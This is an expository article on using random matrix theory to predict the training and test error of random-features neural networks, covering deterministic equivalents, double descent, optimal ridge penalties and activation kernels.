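# Predicting the error of one-hidden-layer neural networks with random matrix theory: how the activation function enters

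## Random hidden layers and the linear theory behind them

A neural network with one hidden layer forms many weighted sums of the input's coordinates and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each sum. It then combines the results into a prediction using a second set of weights. Ordinary training adjusts both sets. In a random features model, the first set is chosen at random and then held fixed, so training adjusts only the second. This restriction makes it possible to calculate the model's error on training data and new data without simulation when the network and the data set are large.

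The computation uses random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large matrices with random entries. The statistician John Wishart and the physicist Eugene Wigner began the subject, which was long used mainly in physics, statistics and wireless communication. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (Liao and Mahoney, 2026) surveys its extension to neural networks, where the theory must also account for the activation function. Two common choices are ReLU, which is max(t, 0), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. It is not obvious which of the many differences between these functions change the error. The formulas for nonlinear networks take their structure from those for linear regression, which are older and much simpler.

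### The network and its two errors

Take n training samples x₁, …, xₙ, each a vector of p numbers, and put them side by side as the columns of a p-by-n matrix X. Their labels form a vector y. The hidden layer has d neurons, whose weights are the rows of a d-by-p matrix W. For an input x the network's output is

ŷ(x) = βᵀφ(Wx),

where φ acts on each entry separately and β holds the d output weights. The d-by-n matrix Φ = φ(WX) collects the hidden-layer outputs for all the training samples. The training error is the mean squared miss, ‖y − Φᵀβ‖²/n, and the test error is the same average over fresh samples.

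Ridge regression chooses the β that minimises ‖y − Φᵀβ‖²/n + γ‖β‖². The penalty γ keeps the weights small. For γ > 0 there is exactly one minimiser,

β̂ = ΦQy/n, with Q = (ΦᵀΦ/n + γI)⁻¹.

The n-by-n Gram matrix ΦᵀΦ/n holds the inner products between the samples' hidden-layer outputs, and Q is its resolvent. Substituting β̂ into the model gives the training residuals γQy, so the training error is γ²yᵀQ²y/n. The training error therefore depends on the random first layer only through Q. The test error depends on Q and also on the hidden-layer outputs of the test samples.

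As γ goes to 0, the solution becomes "ridgeless". If the features are rich enough to fit the training labels exactly, many vectors β do so, and the ridgeless solution is the shortest of them. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) recall in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent started from β = 0 ends at the same vector. This is one reason for the interest in this limit.

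Fixing W makes the output linear in β, so the squared error is quadratic in β and a single matrix inversion finds its minimum. If W were trained too, β would multiply a nonlinear function of other unknowns, and no such formula would exist. The output is still nonlinear in the input, because each neuron computes φ(w·x) for its own weight vector w. The model is therefore a linear regression on d new variables, each a nonlinear function of the original p. The vast majority of solvable models of network training have this form, according to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024).

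A random, fixed hidden layer cannot adapt to the labels. This matters little for some very wide networks, whose weights hardly move from their random starting values during training. Their output is then close to linear in these small weight changes, which again gives a regression on random features. Hastie and colleagues use this to connect linear models with neural networks, and they state that the connection holds only in this "lazy" regime.

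### Large matrices that do not settle on their mean

In classical statistics, the number of samples grows while the number of dimensions stays fixed. In the proportional regime, n, p and d grow together at fixed ratios, and some familiar intuitions no longer hold.

The simplest example has no hidden layer. Let the entries of X be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and consider the p-by-p sample covariance matrix Ĉ = XXᵀ/n. Its mean is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues all equal 1. If p stays fixed while n grows, Ĉ converges to the identity by the law of large numbers. If p = n/2, each entry of Ĉ is still within about 1/√n of its mean, but the p² small errors together keep the eigenvalues from converging to 1. They spread over an interval from about 0.09 to 2.91, however large n becomes.

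A random vector does not stay close to its mean as its length n grows, but the average of its entries can still converge. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the vector lies at a squared distance of about n from its mean, and two such vectors lie at a squared distance of about 2n from each other. The average of the entries nevertheless goes to 0. Similarly, suitable scalar summaries of a random matrix converge even though the matrix does not, and the error of a regression is a scalar summary.

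The resolvent gives access to these summaries. For a symmetric n-by-n matrix M and a number z that is not one of its eigenvalues, the resolvent is (M − zI)⁻¹; the matrix Q above is the case z = −γ. If M has eigenvalues λᵢ and unit eigenvectors uᵢ, the resolvent is the sum of the matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ/(λᵢ − z), so it carries the eigenvectors along with the eigenvalues. Its normalised trace,

m(z) = (1/n) Σ 1/(λᵢ − z),

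is the Stieltjes transform of the eigenvalue distribution. It drops the eigenvectors but keeps everything about the eigenvalues: the imaginary part of m just above the real axis, divided by π, is their density. Where the eigenvectors matter one looks at bilinear forms aᵀQb. Integrating such a form around a loop in the complex plane that encloses some of the eigenvalues extracts the contribution of just those eigenvectors.

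A deterministic equivalent of Q is a non-random matrix Q̃ for which tr(AQ)/n − tr(AQ̃)/n and aᵀQb − aᵀQ̃b both go to 0, for any fixed matrix A and vectors a and b of bounded size. Q and Q̃ need not be close as matrices. For each draw of Q, they differ appreciably in some direction, but that direction depends on Q, so fixed vectors a and b will almost surely not align with it.

### The equivalent for a sample covariance matrix

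Suppose now that the inputs have a general covariance matrix C, so that each sample is C^(1/2) times a vector of independent entries. Write Qₚ = (Ĉ + γI)⁻¹ for the p-by-p resolvent of the sample covariance. Its deterministic equivalent is

Q̃ₚ = (C/(1 + δ) + γI)⁻¹, with δ = tr(CQ̃ₚ)/n.

δ appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to solve for it, but this is easy because it is a single positive number. The true covariance and this one scalar replace the random p-by-p matrix.

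Liao and Mahoney give a short heuristic derivation. Guess that the equivalent has the form (F + γI)⁻¹ for some unknown F. The difference between the resolvent and the guess is then exactly Qₚ(F − Ĉ)Q̃ₚ. Since Ĉ is the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, one needs the mean of Qₚxᵢxᵢᵀ, and the obstacle is that Qₚ itself depends on xᵢ. So take sample i out, and call the resolvent without it Q₋ᵢ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which describes how an inverse changes when one adds a single product xᵢxᵢᵀ, gives

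Qₚxᵢ = Q₋ᵢxᵢ / (1 + xᵢᵀQ₋ᵢxᵢ/n).

Now xᵢ and Q₋ᵢ are independent. The quadratic form in the denominator combines many coordinates and concentrates around tr(CQ₋ᵢ)/n. Leaving out one sample barely changes this trace, so the quadratic form is approximately δ. In the numerator, xᵢxᵢᵀ averages to C. The mean difference is therefore close to E[Qₚ](F − C/(1 + δ))Q̃ₚ, which vanishes when F = C/(1 + δ). The factor 1 + δ measures how much a sample's presence in the data damps its effect on the resolvent.

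Stark and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, sharpen older versions of this theorem by bounding the error of the approximation, which is of order 1/√n for a bilinear form and 1/n for a normalised trace. They assume independent entries with bounded fourth moments, a covariance matrix of bounded size, and a ridge bounded away from 0. They also give a counterexample to the assertion behind an averaging argument in a 2011 paper by Rubio and Mestre, whose theorem Hastie and colleagues use in one of their proofs. They supply averaging bounds that do hold for sample covariance matrices and re-prove a version of Rubio and Mestre's theorem in that setting, with somewhat stronger moment conditions for almost-sure convergence.

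The equivalent can also be written in terms of κ = γ(1 + δ), as γQ̃ₚ = κ(C + κI)⁻¹. This is what the true covariance C would give with a ridge of κ instead of γ. Atanasov and colleagues build their account around the idea that the noise in a finite sample behaves like extra regularisation, since κ is always larger than γ.

When C is the identity everything becomes explicit. Write c = p/n. The equivalent is m(−γ) times the identity, δ equals cm(−γ), and the equation for δ turns into a quadratic,

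cγm² + (1 − c + γ)m − 1 = 0,

of which m(−γ) is the positive root. The eigenvalue distribution with this Stieltjes transform is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which dates from 1967. It fills the interval between (1 − √c)² and (1 + √c)², and if c > 1 it also puts a share 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues at exactly 0, since n samples cannot span p dimensions. The interval quoted above for p = n/2 comes from these edges. As c approaches 1 from either side the lower edge drops to 0: it is 0.086 at c = 0.5 and only 0.0026 at c = 0.9.

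As the penalty γ goes to 0, the effective ridge κ also goes to 0 if c < 1, but tends to c − 1 if c > 1. A regression with twice as many dimensions as samples (c = 2) therefore has an effective ridge of 1 even with no penalty.

### Double descent in linear regression

To get from the resolvent to an error, suppose that the labels follow y = β∗·x + ε, with noise ε of variance σ², and fit β by ridge regression on the inputs themselves. The inputs serve as the features here, so p stands where the width d stands in the network. Measure the test error as the mean squared gap between the fitted prediction and β∗·x on a new input. (This leaves out the noise in the new label, which would add σ² to every figure.) The fitted vector misses β∗ by two terms, −γQₚβ∗ and QₚXε/n. The first is bias, the shrinkage that the penalty causes; the second is variance, the noise that the fit has absorbed. Squaring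 and averaging over the noise gives

γ²β∗ᵀQₚ²β∗ + (σ²/n)(tr Qₚ − γ tr Qₚ²).

The square Qₚ² needs care. Its equivalent is not the square of Q̃ₚ, because squaring a random quantity and then averaging gives more than averaging first. But Qₚ² is the derivative of the resolvent in z, and derivatives do carry over. The limiting error is therefore

γ²‖β∗‖²m′(−γ) + σ²c[m(−γ) − γm′(−γ)],

as Hastie and colleagues state it. A reader who looks up the corresponding formula in Liao and Mahoney will find the sign of m′ reversed, which would make the bias term negative.

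Letting γ go to 0 leaves

‖β∗‖² max(1 − 1/c, 0) + σ²/(max(c, 1/c) − 1).

At c = 1/2 the error equals σ². Classical theory, which holds p fixed, gives σ²p/n, half as much. At c = 2 the error equals ‖β∗‖²/2 + σ². It diverges as c approaches 1, because 1/c also approaches 1 and the second denominator goes to zero. The table lists the formula's values for ‖β∗‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, next to the error under the best choice of ridge penalty.

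| p/n | Ridgeless test error | Test error with the best ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.084 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.228 |
| 0.99 | 9.900 | 0.266 |
| 1.01 | 10.010 | 0.274 |
| 1.1 | 1.091 | 0.312 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.574 |
| 10 | 0.911 | 0.910 |

The error peaks at p = n and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Below the peak, the error is all variance. It grows near c = 1 because fitting divides the noise by the eigenvalues of Ĉ, some of which are almost 0 there. Past the peak, many solutions fit the data exactly, and the ridgeless solution is the shortest of them. As p grows, it can spread the same fit over more coordinates, so its length and variance shrink. Bias grows at the same time, because the solution lies in the n-dimensional space that the samples span and misses a share 1 − 1/c of ‖β∗‖². In the example, the sum of bias and variance falls to 0.53 near c = 1.46 and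 then rises towards 1, the error of always predicting zero.

From the bottom of the table to the top, c falls because n rises, and more data can make the ridgeless fit worse. Liao and Mahoney simulated this case with p = 512 and the same signal and noise, averaging over 30 runs. The test error peaked at n = p with γ = 10⁻⁵, but the peak largely disappeared with γ = 0.1. At n = p, the formula gives errors of about 15.8 for γ = 10⁻⁵ and 0.27 for γ = 0.1.

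Double descent does not by itself imply that large models are best. In the table, the error is lowest at the smallest c. Hastie and colleagues show that this can change when the labels also depend on features that the regression does not observe, and the observed share of the signal grows with c. The unobserved features act as additional noise, which shrinks as more features are observed. If the unobserved share falls slowly enough, for example as (1 + c)^(−a) with a at most 1 + σ²/‖β∗‖², and the signal is stronger than the noise, the error is lowest at a value of c beyond the peak.

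### The best ridge

One can read off the best penalty by differentiating the limiting error in γ. The derivative is the product of ‖β∗‖²γ − cσ² and a factor that is always positive (twice the average of λ/(λ + γ)³ over the Marchenko–Pastur law). The error therefore falls until

γ = cσ²/‖β∗‖²

and rises afterwards. At the minimum it equals σ²cm(−γ), which produces the last column of the table. That column has no peak. It rises steadily with c, so double descent in this model is a symptom of too little regularisation.

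The same penalty is also best for covariances other than the identity. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, allowed an arbitrary covariance C and assumed that the true coefficients are random with no preferred direction. They set σ² = 1 and count the noise of the new label in the error. With the best ridge penalty, their limiting error is 1 + δ times the noise variance, where 1 + δ is the factor defined above by which a sample damps its own effect.

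The best ridge also depends on the direction of β∗. When β∗ points along the leading eigenvectors of C, Hastie and colleagues find cases with many more dimensions than samples in which the best ridge is 0, even though the labels are noisy. In their model, a few hidden factors drive both labels and inputs, and independent noise in each input coordinate already acts as a ridge. In practice σ² and ‖β∗‖ are unknown, but for identity covariance Hastie and colleagues prove that leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each sample from all the others, picks a ridge with the same limiting error as the best one.

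### Two ways to replace a curve by a line

Everything so far concerns regression on the inputs. With a hidden layer, the Gram matrix contains φ, and its equivalent has a similar form, with a kernel matrix K in place of C. To find what φ contributes, we would like to replace it with a linear function, and the right function depends on the size of the neuron's input.

Suppose the weights of a neuron are independent Gaussians of variance 1/p and the input x has length 1. Then w·x is of order 1/√p, which is close to 0 for large p, so Taylor's theorem gives φ(t) ≈ φ(0) + φ′(0)t. For tanh this approximation is t, and the network is nearly linear. If the weights have variance 1 instead, w·x is a standard Gaussian in any dimension and doesn't concentrate near 0. About a third of the time it falls outside the interval from −1 to 1, where tanh has begun to flatten. An expansion around one point then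 doesn't work, and we need an approximation that is good on average over the Gaussian.

Hermite polynomials supply it. The first three, in normalised form, are 1, t and (t² − 1)/√2. For a standard Gaussian variable ξ each has mean square 1, and the product of any two different ones averages to 0. The Hermite coefficients of φ are its averages against them:

a₀ = E[φ(ξ)], a₁ = E[ξφ(ξ)], a₂ = E[(ξ² − 1)φ(ξ)]/√2,

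and so on for higher degrees. Among all straight lines, a₀ + a₁t is the one closest to φ in mean square. For tanh, a₀ is 0 and a₁ is about 0.606, as Liao and Mahoney compute, so the same function has slope 1 under one scaling of the weights and 0.606 under the other. The squares of all the coefficients add up to E[φ(ξ)²]. What remains of that total after subtracting a₀² and a₁² is the residual r, the part of φ that is neither constant nor linear.

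These coefficients also determine how the outputs of two neurons, or of one neuron on two samples, vary together. If two standard Gaussian variables u and v have correlation ρ, the average of φ(u)φ(v) is a₀² + a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ² + …. In high dimension, unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal, so ρ is of order 1/√p and each term is smaller than the previous one by that factor.

Hastie and colleagues used this expansion for an activation with no constant or linear part, such as a suitably shifted and scaled |t|. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and their first-layer weights are random, so two different neurons have a correlation of order only 1/p, and the covariance of the hidden-layer outputs is nearly the identity. They proved that the ridgeless test error, averaged over random true coefficients, is exactly that of the linear model above with d/n in place of p/n. This error does not depend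 on the input dimension p, even though the d outputs are all functions of the same p numbers and cannot be independent. The labels in this theorem are linear in the hidden-layer outputs. If they were linear in the inputs instead, an activation with a₁ = 0 would discard the part of the data that the labels depend on.

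## A fixed data set with random weights: the error formulas

Hastie and colleagues' theorem on an activation with no linear part assumes Gaussian inputs. Photographs and medical records are not Gaussian, and their exact distribution is unknown. Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by treating the data set as fixed. The first-layer weight matrix W is then the only random object, and whoever builds the network chooses its distribution.

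In this setting, the activation function φ affects the errors only through a kernel. For two inputs a and b, the kernel K(a, b) is the average of φ(w·a)φ(w·b) over random weight vectors w. The n-by-n kernel matrix K holds these averages for all pairs of training samples, and it is deterministic once the data and φ are fixed. Two activation functions with the same kernel have the same errors at large size.

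### Neurons in the role of samples

Let wⱼ be the weight vector of neuron j, and let the vector sⱼ = φ(Xᵀwⱼ) collect that neuron's outputs on all n training samples. The Gram matrix is a sum over neurons,

ΦᵀΦ/n = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼsⱼᵀ.

The vectors s₁, …, s_d are independent draws from one distribution, and the mean of sⱼsⱼᵀ is K. The Gram matrix therefore has the structure of a sample covariance matrix, with neurons as the samples and training samples as the dimensions. If d is much larger than n, the Gram matrix is close to its mean, (d/n)K. In the proportional regime it is not close to its mean, so we again need a deterministic equivalent for its resolvent Q.

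The equivalent for sample covariance matrices required each vector to be C^(1/2) times a vector of independent entries. The vector sⱼ does not have this form, because its n entries are all nonlinear functions of the same p weights. Louart and colleagues use smoothness in place of independence. They assume that φ is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some constant. ReLU, the absolute value and tanh satisfy this condition. The sign function does not, because it jumps at 0, and neither does t², because its slope grows without limit. The entries of W must have mean 0 and variance 1, and each must be a Lipschitz function of its own standard Gaussian variable. Gaussian weights and suitably scaled uniform weights both qualify.

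The last assumption is that the labels and the largest singular value ‖X‖ of the data matrix stay bounded as n, p and d grow in proportion. Each input then has bounded length, so w·x has bounded variance and need not concentrate near 0. If the samples share a large common mean, that mean alone gives X a singular value of order √n, which violates the bound, but centring the data removes the mean.

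### Concentration without independent entries

In the derivation for sample covariance matrices, everything turned on a quadratic form in one sample being nearly deterministic. The corresponding form here is sᵀAs/n, where s is the output vector of one neuron and A is a fixed matrix with norm at most 1. Its mean is tr(KA)/n. Louart and colleagues prove that

P(|sᵀAs/n − tr(KA)/n| > t) ≤ C exp(−cn min(t, t²))

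for constants C and c that do not depend on n.

The argument starts from a standard inequality for Gaussian vectors. If a function of a Gaussian vector has slope at most L, its value lies further than t from its mean with probability at most C exp(−ct²/L²), whatever the dimension. For Gaussian weights, the map from w to s has slope at most ‖X‖ times the largest slope of φ. The length of s therefore barely fluctuates, and ‖s‖/√n stays below some constant M except with exponentially small probability.

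The quadratic form sᵀAs/n is not Lipschitz, because its slope grows with ‖s‖. But where ‖s‖ is below M√n, its slope is at most 2M/√n, so the Gaussian inequality applies and gives fluctuations of order 1/√n. Vectors longer than M√n are rare and contribute almost nothing to the mean. The argument does not require the entries of s to be independent.

### Removing one neuron

The rest follows the derivation for sample covariance matrices, with neurons taken out in place of samples. Let Q₋ⱼ be the resolvent of the network without neuron j. It is independent of sⱼ and has norm at most 1/γ, so the concentration inequality applies to the denominator in the Sherman–Morrison formula, 1 + sⱼᵀQ₋ⱼsⱼ/n, which is therefore close to one number 1 + δ. The exponential bound is strong enough to cover all d neurons at once. Since sⱼsⱼᵀ averages to K, each of the d neurons contributes K/(1 + δ), divided by n,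 and the result is

Q̃ = ((d/n)K/(1 + δ) + γI)⁻¹, with δ = tr(KQ̃)/n.

Louart and colleagues bound the norm of E[Q] − Q̃ by a constant times n^(−1/2+ε), for any ε > 0. Most of this error comes from replacing the random denominators by 1 + δ. Putting the missing neuron back adds an error of only order 1/n. The bound applies to the mean of Q because Q itself still fluctuates. But traces of Q and the training error concentrate around their means, by the same Lipschitz argument.

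The equation for δ has exactly one positive solution. If K has eigenvalues k₁, …, kₙ, the right-hand side is the average of kᵢ(1 + δ)/((d/n)kᵢ + γ(1 + δ)). This average is positive at δ = 0, increasing, concave and bounded in δ, so it equals δ at exactly one positive value. Repeated substitution from any starting value converges to this solution. Because the equation depends on K only through its eigenvalues, one eigenvalue decomposition is enough for every γ and every width.

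The equivalent is easier to read with an effective ridge,

κ = γ(1 + δ)n/d,

because then γQ̃ = κ(K + κI)⁻¹. This is the matrix that maps the labels to the training residuals in kernel ridge regression, the method that results from giving the network infinitely many neurons. An infinitely wide network would have (d/n)K as its Gram matrix and hence an effective ridge of γn/d. The finite number of neurons multiplies that ridge by 1 + δ.

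### The training error

The training error is γ²yᵀQ²y/n. As in linear regression, Q² needs its own equivalent, which is not Q̃². For example, when K = I and there are fewer neurons than samples, γQ approaches a random projection as γ goes to 0. It projects onto the directions in the n-dimensional space of labels that the d neurons cannot fit, and its average is (1 − d/n)I. A projection equals its own square, so the average of the square is also (1 − d/n)I, not the (1 − d/n)²I obtained by squaring the average. With half as many neurons as samples and labels with mean square 1, using Q̃² would give a training error of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.5.

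Differentiation again supplies the right equivalent. The derivative of Q in γ is −Q², and so

yᵀQ²y = −(∂/∂γ) yᵀQy.

On the right-hand side we may replace Q by Q̃ and then differentiate, as long as we remember that δ also depends on γ. Write Ψ for (d/n)K/(1 + δ), so that Q̃ = (Ψ + γI)⁻¹. Then

−∂Q̃/∂γ = Q̃² + hQ̃ΨQ̃, where h = −(∂δ/∂γ)/(1 + δ).

Differentiating the equation for δ in the same way gives h = tr(ΨQ̃²)/d + h tr((ΨQ̃)²)/d, and hence

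h = tr(ΨQ̃²)/(d − tr((ΨQ̃)²)).

The training error therefore settles on

(γ²/n) yᵀ(Q̃² + hQ̃ΨQ̃)y.

Louart and colleagues prove almost sure convergence to this value, with an error smaller than n^(−1/2+ε). They do not differentiate. They find an equivalent for the mean of QAQ for a general matrix A, namely

Q̃AQ̃ + [tr(ΨQ̃AQ̃)/(d − tr((ΨQ̃)²))] Q̃ΨQ̃,

which reduces to the expression above when A = I. The longer route pays off for the test error, where matrices other than I stand between the two resolvents.

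In terms of κ the formula becomes more transparent. Let P = K(K + κI)⁻¹, the matrix that maps the labels to the fitted values in kernel ridge regression, and let

B = yᵀK(K + κI)⁻²y / (d − tr P²).

The limiting training error is then

(κ²/n) [yᵀ(K + κI)⁻²y + B tr(K(K + κI)⁻²)].

The first term is the training error of kernel ridge regression with ridge κ. A component of the labels along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue k contributes to it with weight κ²/(k + κ)², so the fit reproduces components with k far above κ and misses those with k far below. The second term comes from the randomness of the weights. The quantity B is the limit of ‖β̂‖², the squared length of the fitted output weights. A label component contributes to B in proportion to k/(k + κ)². This factor is largest at k = κ, where the fit reproduces half of the component.

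The activation function thus affects the training error by setting the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K, and the eigenvectors may or may not line up with the labels.

### What happens as the penalty vanishes

Substituting κ into the equation for δ turns it into

nγ = κ(d − tr P).

The trace of P measures how many label directions the fit uses. An eigenvector of K with eigenvalue k adds k/(k + κ) to the trace, a number between 0 and 1, so the trace falls as κ rises. As γ goes to 0, the left side also goes to 0, so either κ or the bracket on the right must go to 0.

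Suppose first that K is invertible and d is larger than n. The trace of P is at most n, so the bracket stays positive and κ goes to 0. The trace then tends to n, and the definition of κ gives

δ → 1/(d/n − 1),

whatever the invertible matrix K. With twice as many neurons as samples, δ tends to 1. Louart and colleagues state at one point that δ tends to 0 in this case. Their own later calculation contradicts this: for a kernel matrix of rank r below d, they find the limit r/(d − r), which agrees with the value above when r = n. The slip does no harm to their conclusion that the training error vanishes, for which δ only has to stay finite.

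If K has rank r smaller than both n and d, the training error tends to a non-zero limit, the mean square of the part of the labels outside the column space of K. The simplest example is a linear activation, for which K = XᵀX has rank at most p. With more samples than input dimensions, the network then cannot fit arbitrary labels, however many neurons it has.

Now let K be invertible and d smaller than n. The trace of P would exceed d if κ went to 0, so κ tends instead to the positive number κ₀ at which the trace equals d. In other words, a network with d neurons has exactly d degrees of freedom to spend, and κ₀ determines how it distributes them over the eigenvectors of K. Since δ equals κd/(γn) − 1, it grows like 1/γ. The expression that Louart and colleagues give for the limiting training error in this case is long, but the condition tr P = d collapses it to

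(κ₀/n) yᵀ(K + κ₀I)⁻¹y.

For K = I, the condition gives κ₀ = n/d − 1, and the error is 1 − d/n for labels with mean square 1. If the labels are pure noise of variance 1, the average error is also 1 − d/n for any invertible K, because the trace of I − P is n − d. The error is smaller when the labels align with the leading eigenvectors of K.

### Kernels in closed form

These formulas require computing K. The average over w is a p-dimensional integral whose integrand depends on w only through w·a and w·b, so for Gaussian weights it reduces to an integral over the plane that a and b span.

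If θ is the angle between a and b, and ρ = cos θ, then for ReLU the product φ(w·a)φ(w·b) is nonzero only where w·a and w·b are both positive, which is a wedge of angle π − θ. In polar coordinates, the radial integral of r³exp(−r²/2) is 2, and the angular integral of cos(u)cos(u − θ) over the wedge is ½[(π − θ)cos θ + sin θ]. The product of these two integrals and ‖a‖‖b‖/(2π) is the ReLU entry in the table, where π − θ is written as arccos(−ρ).

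Louart and colleagues derive most of the others by similar steps. The last two columns give each kernel's value for two unit vectors. If the vectors are orthogonal, the value is a₀², the square of the activation's Gaussian mean. If they are identical, it is the mean of φ².

| Activation | K(a, b) for Gaussian weights | Orthogonal | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, t | a·b | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU | (‖a‖‖b‖/2π) [ρ arccos(−ρ) + √(1 − ρ²)] | 0.159 | 0.5 |
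| Absolute value | (2‖a‖‖b‖/π) [ρ arcsin ρ + √(1 − ρ²)] | 0.637 | 1 |
| erf | (2/π) arcsin(2a·b / √((1 + 2‖a‖²)(1 + 2‖b‖²))) | 0 | 0.465 |
| Sign | (2/π) arcsin ρ | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine | exp(−(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)/2) cosh(a·b) | 0.368 | 0.568 |
| Sine | exp(−(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)/2) sinh(a·b) | 0 | 0.432 |

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh. For erf, cosine and sine, changing the length of an input changes the shape of the kernel. For the other activations in the table, lengthening an input only multiplies the kernel by a constant, except for the sign function, whose kernel does not change.

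Several entries are related. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2. Because t is odd and |t| is even, the cross terms average to 0, and the ReLU kernel is a quarter of the sum of the linear and absolute-value kernels. This relation provides a check on the absolute-value entry. Another check is the case a = b, where the absolute-value kernel must equal the mean of (w·a)², which is ‖a‖². The cosine and sine kernels add up to the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2), so a layer in which half of the neurons compute cosines and half compute sines approximates regression with a Gaussian kernel, up to a factor of 2.

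All of these entries assume Gaussian weights, and weights from another distribution can give a different K even if their variance is the same.

### The test error

Take n′ test inputs x′ with labels y′, and let k(x′) be the vector of kernel values between a test input and the n training samples. The network's prediction at x′ is

(1/n) Σⱼ φ(wⱼ·x′) sⱼᵀQy.

Removing neuron j from Q, as before, gives the mean prediction,

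f(x′) = k(x′)ᵀ(K + κI)⁻¹y,

which is the prediction of kernel ridge regression with ridge κ. The squared error also contains the mean of the squared prediction, a double sum over neurons. In a term with two different neurons, one has to remove both from Q, one after the other. The terms in which a neuron meets itself add variance. Collecting everything, Louart and colleagues arrive at a formula that one can rearrange as

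(1/n′) Σ (y′ − f(x′))² + B·R,

where the sum runs over the test samples, B is the limit of ‖β̂‖² from the training formula, and R is the average over test inputs of

K(x′, x′) − 2k(x′)ᵀ(K + κI)⁻¹k(x′) + k(x′)ᵀ(K + κI)⁻¹K(K + κI)⁻¹k(x′).

The first term of the test error is the error of kernel ridge regression. To interpret R in the second term, suppose we use kernel ridge regression to estimate a neuron's output at x′ from its outputs on the training samples. The expression above is the mean squared error of that estimate. If a neuron's outputs on the training samples determine its outputs at the test inputs, R is small and the particular random weights matter little. Otherwise, each neuron adds its own error to the prediction, scaled by the output weights β̂. Replacing the test set with the training set gives the formula for the training error, as it should.

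If d grows while the data and γ stay fixed, κ and B both go to 0. If K is invertible, the error then approaches that of kernel regression with no ridge, so the choice of γ stops mattering for very wide networks.

The case K = I again allows explicit numbers. It arises, for example, when the activation is odd and the inputs are orthogonal and of equal length, with φ scaled so that its mean square is 1. The equation for δ is then

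γδ² + (d/n + γ − 1)δ − 1 = 0.

Let the test inputs be orthogonal to the training inputs as well. The training data then carry no information about the test labels, so f(x′) = 0 and R = 1. Predicting 0 everywhere gives the best possible test error, which is 1 because the labels have mean square 1. The network's test error is 1 + B.

| d/n | Training error, γ → 0 | Training error, γ = 0.1 | Test error, γ → 0 | Test error, γ = 0.1 |
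|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.517 | 2.000 | 1.569 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.208 | 10.000 | 2.081 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.116 | 11.000 | 2.158 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.012 | 2.000 | 1.722 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1.111 | 1.108 |

The ridgeless training error reaches 0 at the interpolation threshold, d = n, the smallest width at which the network can fit its training data exactly. The ridgeless test error diverges there, which is double descent again. In this example the whole peak comes from B, because the output weights become very large when the network can only just fit the labels. Without a penalty, B equals 1/(d/n − 1) above the threshold and 1/(n/d − 1) below it. This is the variance term of linear regression with noise of variance 1 and d in place of p. A penalty of 0.1 raises the training error somewhat and removes most of the peak in the test error.

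### From conjecture to theorem

Louart and colleagues proved the training formula but only conjectured the test formula, supporting it with a heuristic derivation and simulations. In the training error, every factor Φᵀ is next to a resolvent, which keeps the norm of QΦᵀ/√n at or below 1/√γ. The test formula is harder to prove because the test error also contains the hidden-layer outputs on the test inputs, which have no resolvent next to them to keep them small. Concentration arguments naturally control the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries, and the resulting bound on its largest singular value can be too large by a factor of order √n. If the activation has a non-zero mean, the largest singular value is in fact large, because the mean alone is enough to make it so.

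Two papers from 2023 give proofs under different assumptions. In *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023) assume that the inputs are random as well as the weights, and that both are Gaussian. They allow several random hidden layers and require Lipschitz activations whose output has mean 0 under the Gaussian distribution of the activation's input. The labels come from a target network that differs from the learner only in its output weights, plus Gaussian noise. For this case they derive the test error on fresh inputs and state that it equals the error of ridge regression on Gaussian features with the same covariance. This is an instance of Gaussian equivalence, the claim that replacing hidden-layer features with Gaussian vectors of the same means and covariances doesn't change the errors. They conjecture the same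 equivalence for other targets and convex losses, and support it with simulations.

Their explicit formula for the matched case, as printed in the February 2023 preprint, replaces the normalised trace of ΩG by the product of the normalised traces of Ω and G, which is not correct in general. Here Ω is the covariance of the features over fresh inputs, and G is the resolvent of ΦΦᵀ/d. Their theorem allows this step for a matrix that does not depend on the weights, but Ω depends on them. The step is correct if Ω is a multiple of the identity. For a linear activation on standard Gaussian inputs, with half as many neurons as input dimensions and far more samples than neurons, the product is twice the true trace. The equivalence with Gaussian features can be derived without this step. For given weights, the features of different samples are independent vectors with covariance Ω, and Schröder and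 colleagues note that the general theory of sample covariance matrices then applies directly.

In *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023) keep the training and test sets fixed and prove the conjecture itself under extra conditions. The test error contains the product of the test features, the training features and the resolvent. They write this product as one block of the inverse of a larger matrix in which the random features appear only linearly. The mean of that inverse nearly satisfies a Dyson equation, a fixed-point equation that involves only the means and covariances of the features.

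The larger matrix is harder to control than an ordinary resolvent because z, which keeps a resolvent bounded, appears on only part of the larger matrix's diagonal. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette therefore add a small imaginary number to the whole diagonal. They prove that small errors in the equation then cause only small errors in its solution, and then let the added number go to 0. Removing one neuron at a time shows that the features' non-Gaussian distribution makes no difference in the limit. The equation reduces to the one for δ, with −1/(1 + δ) as the unknown.

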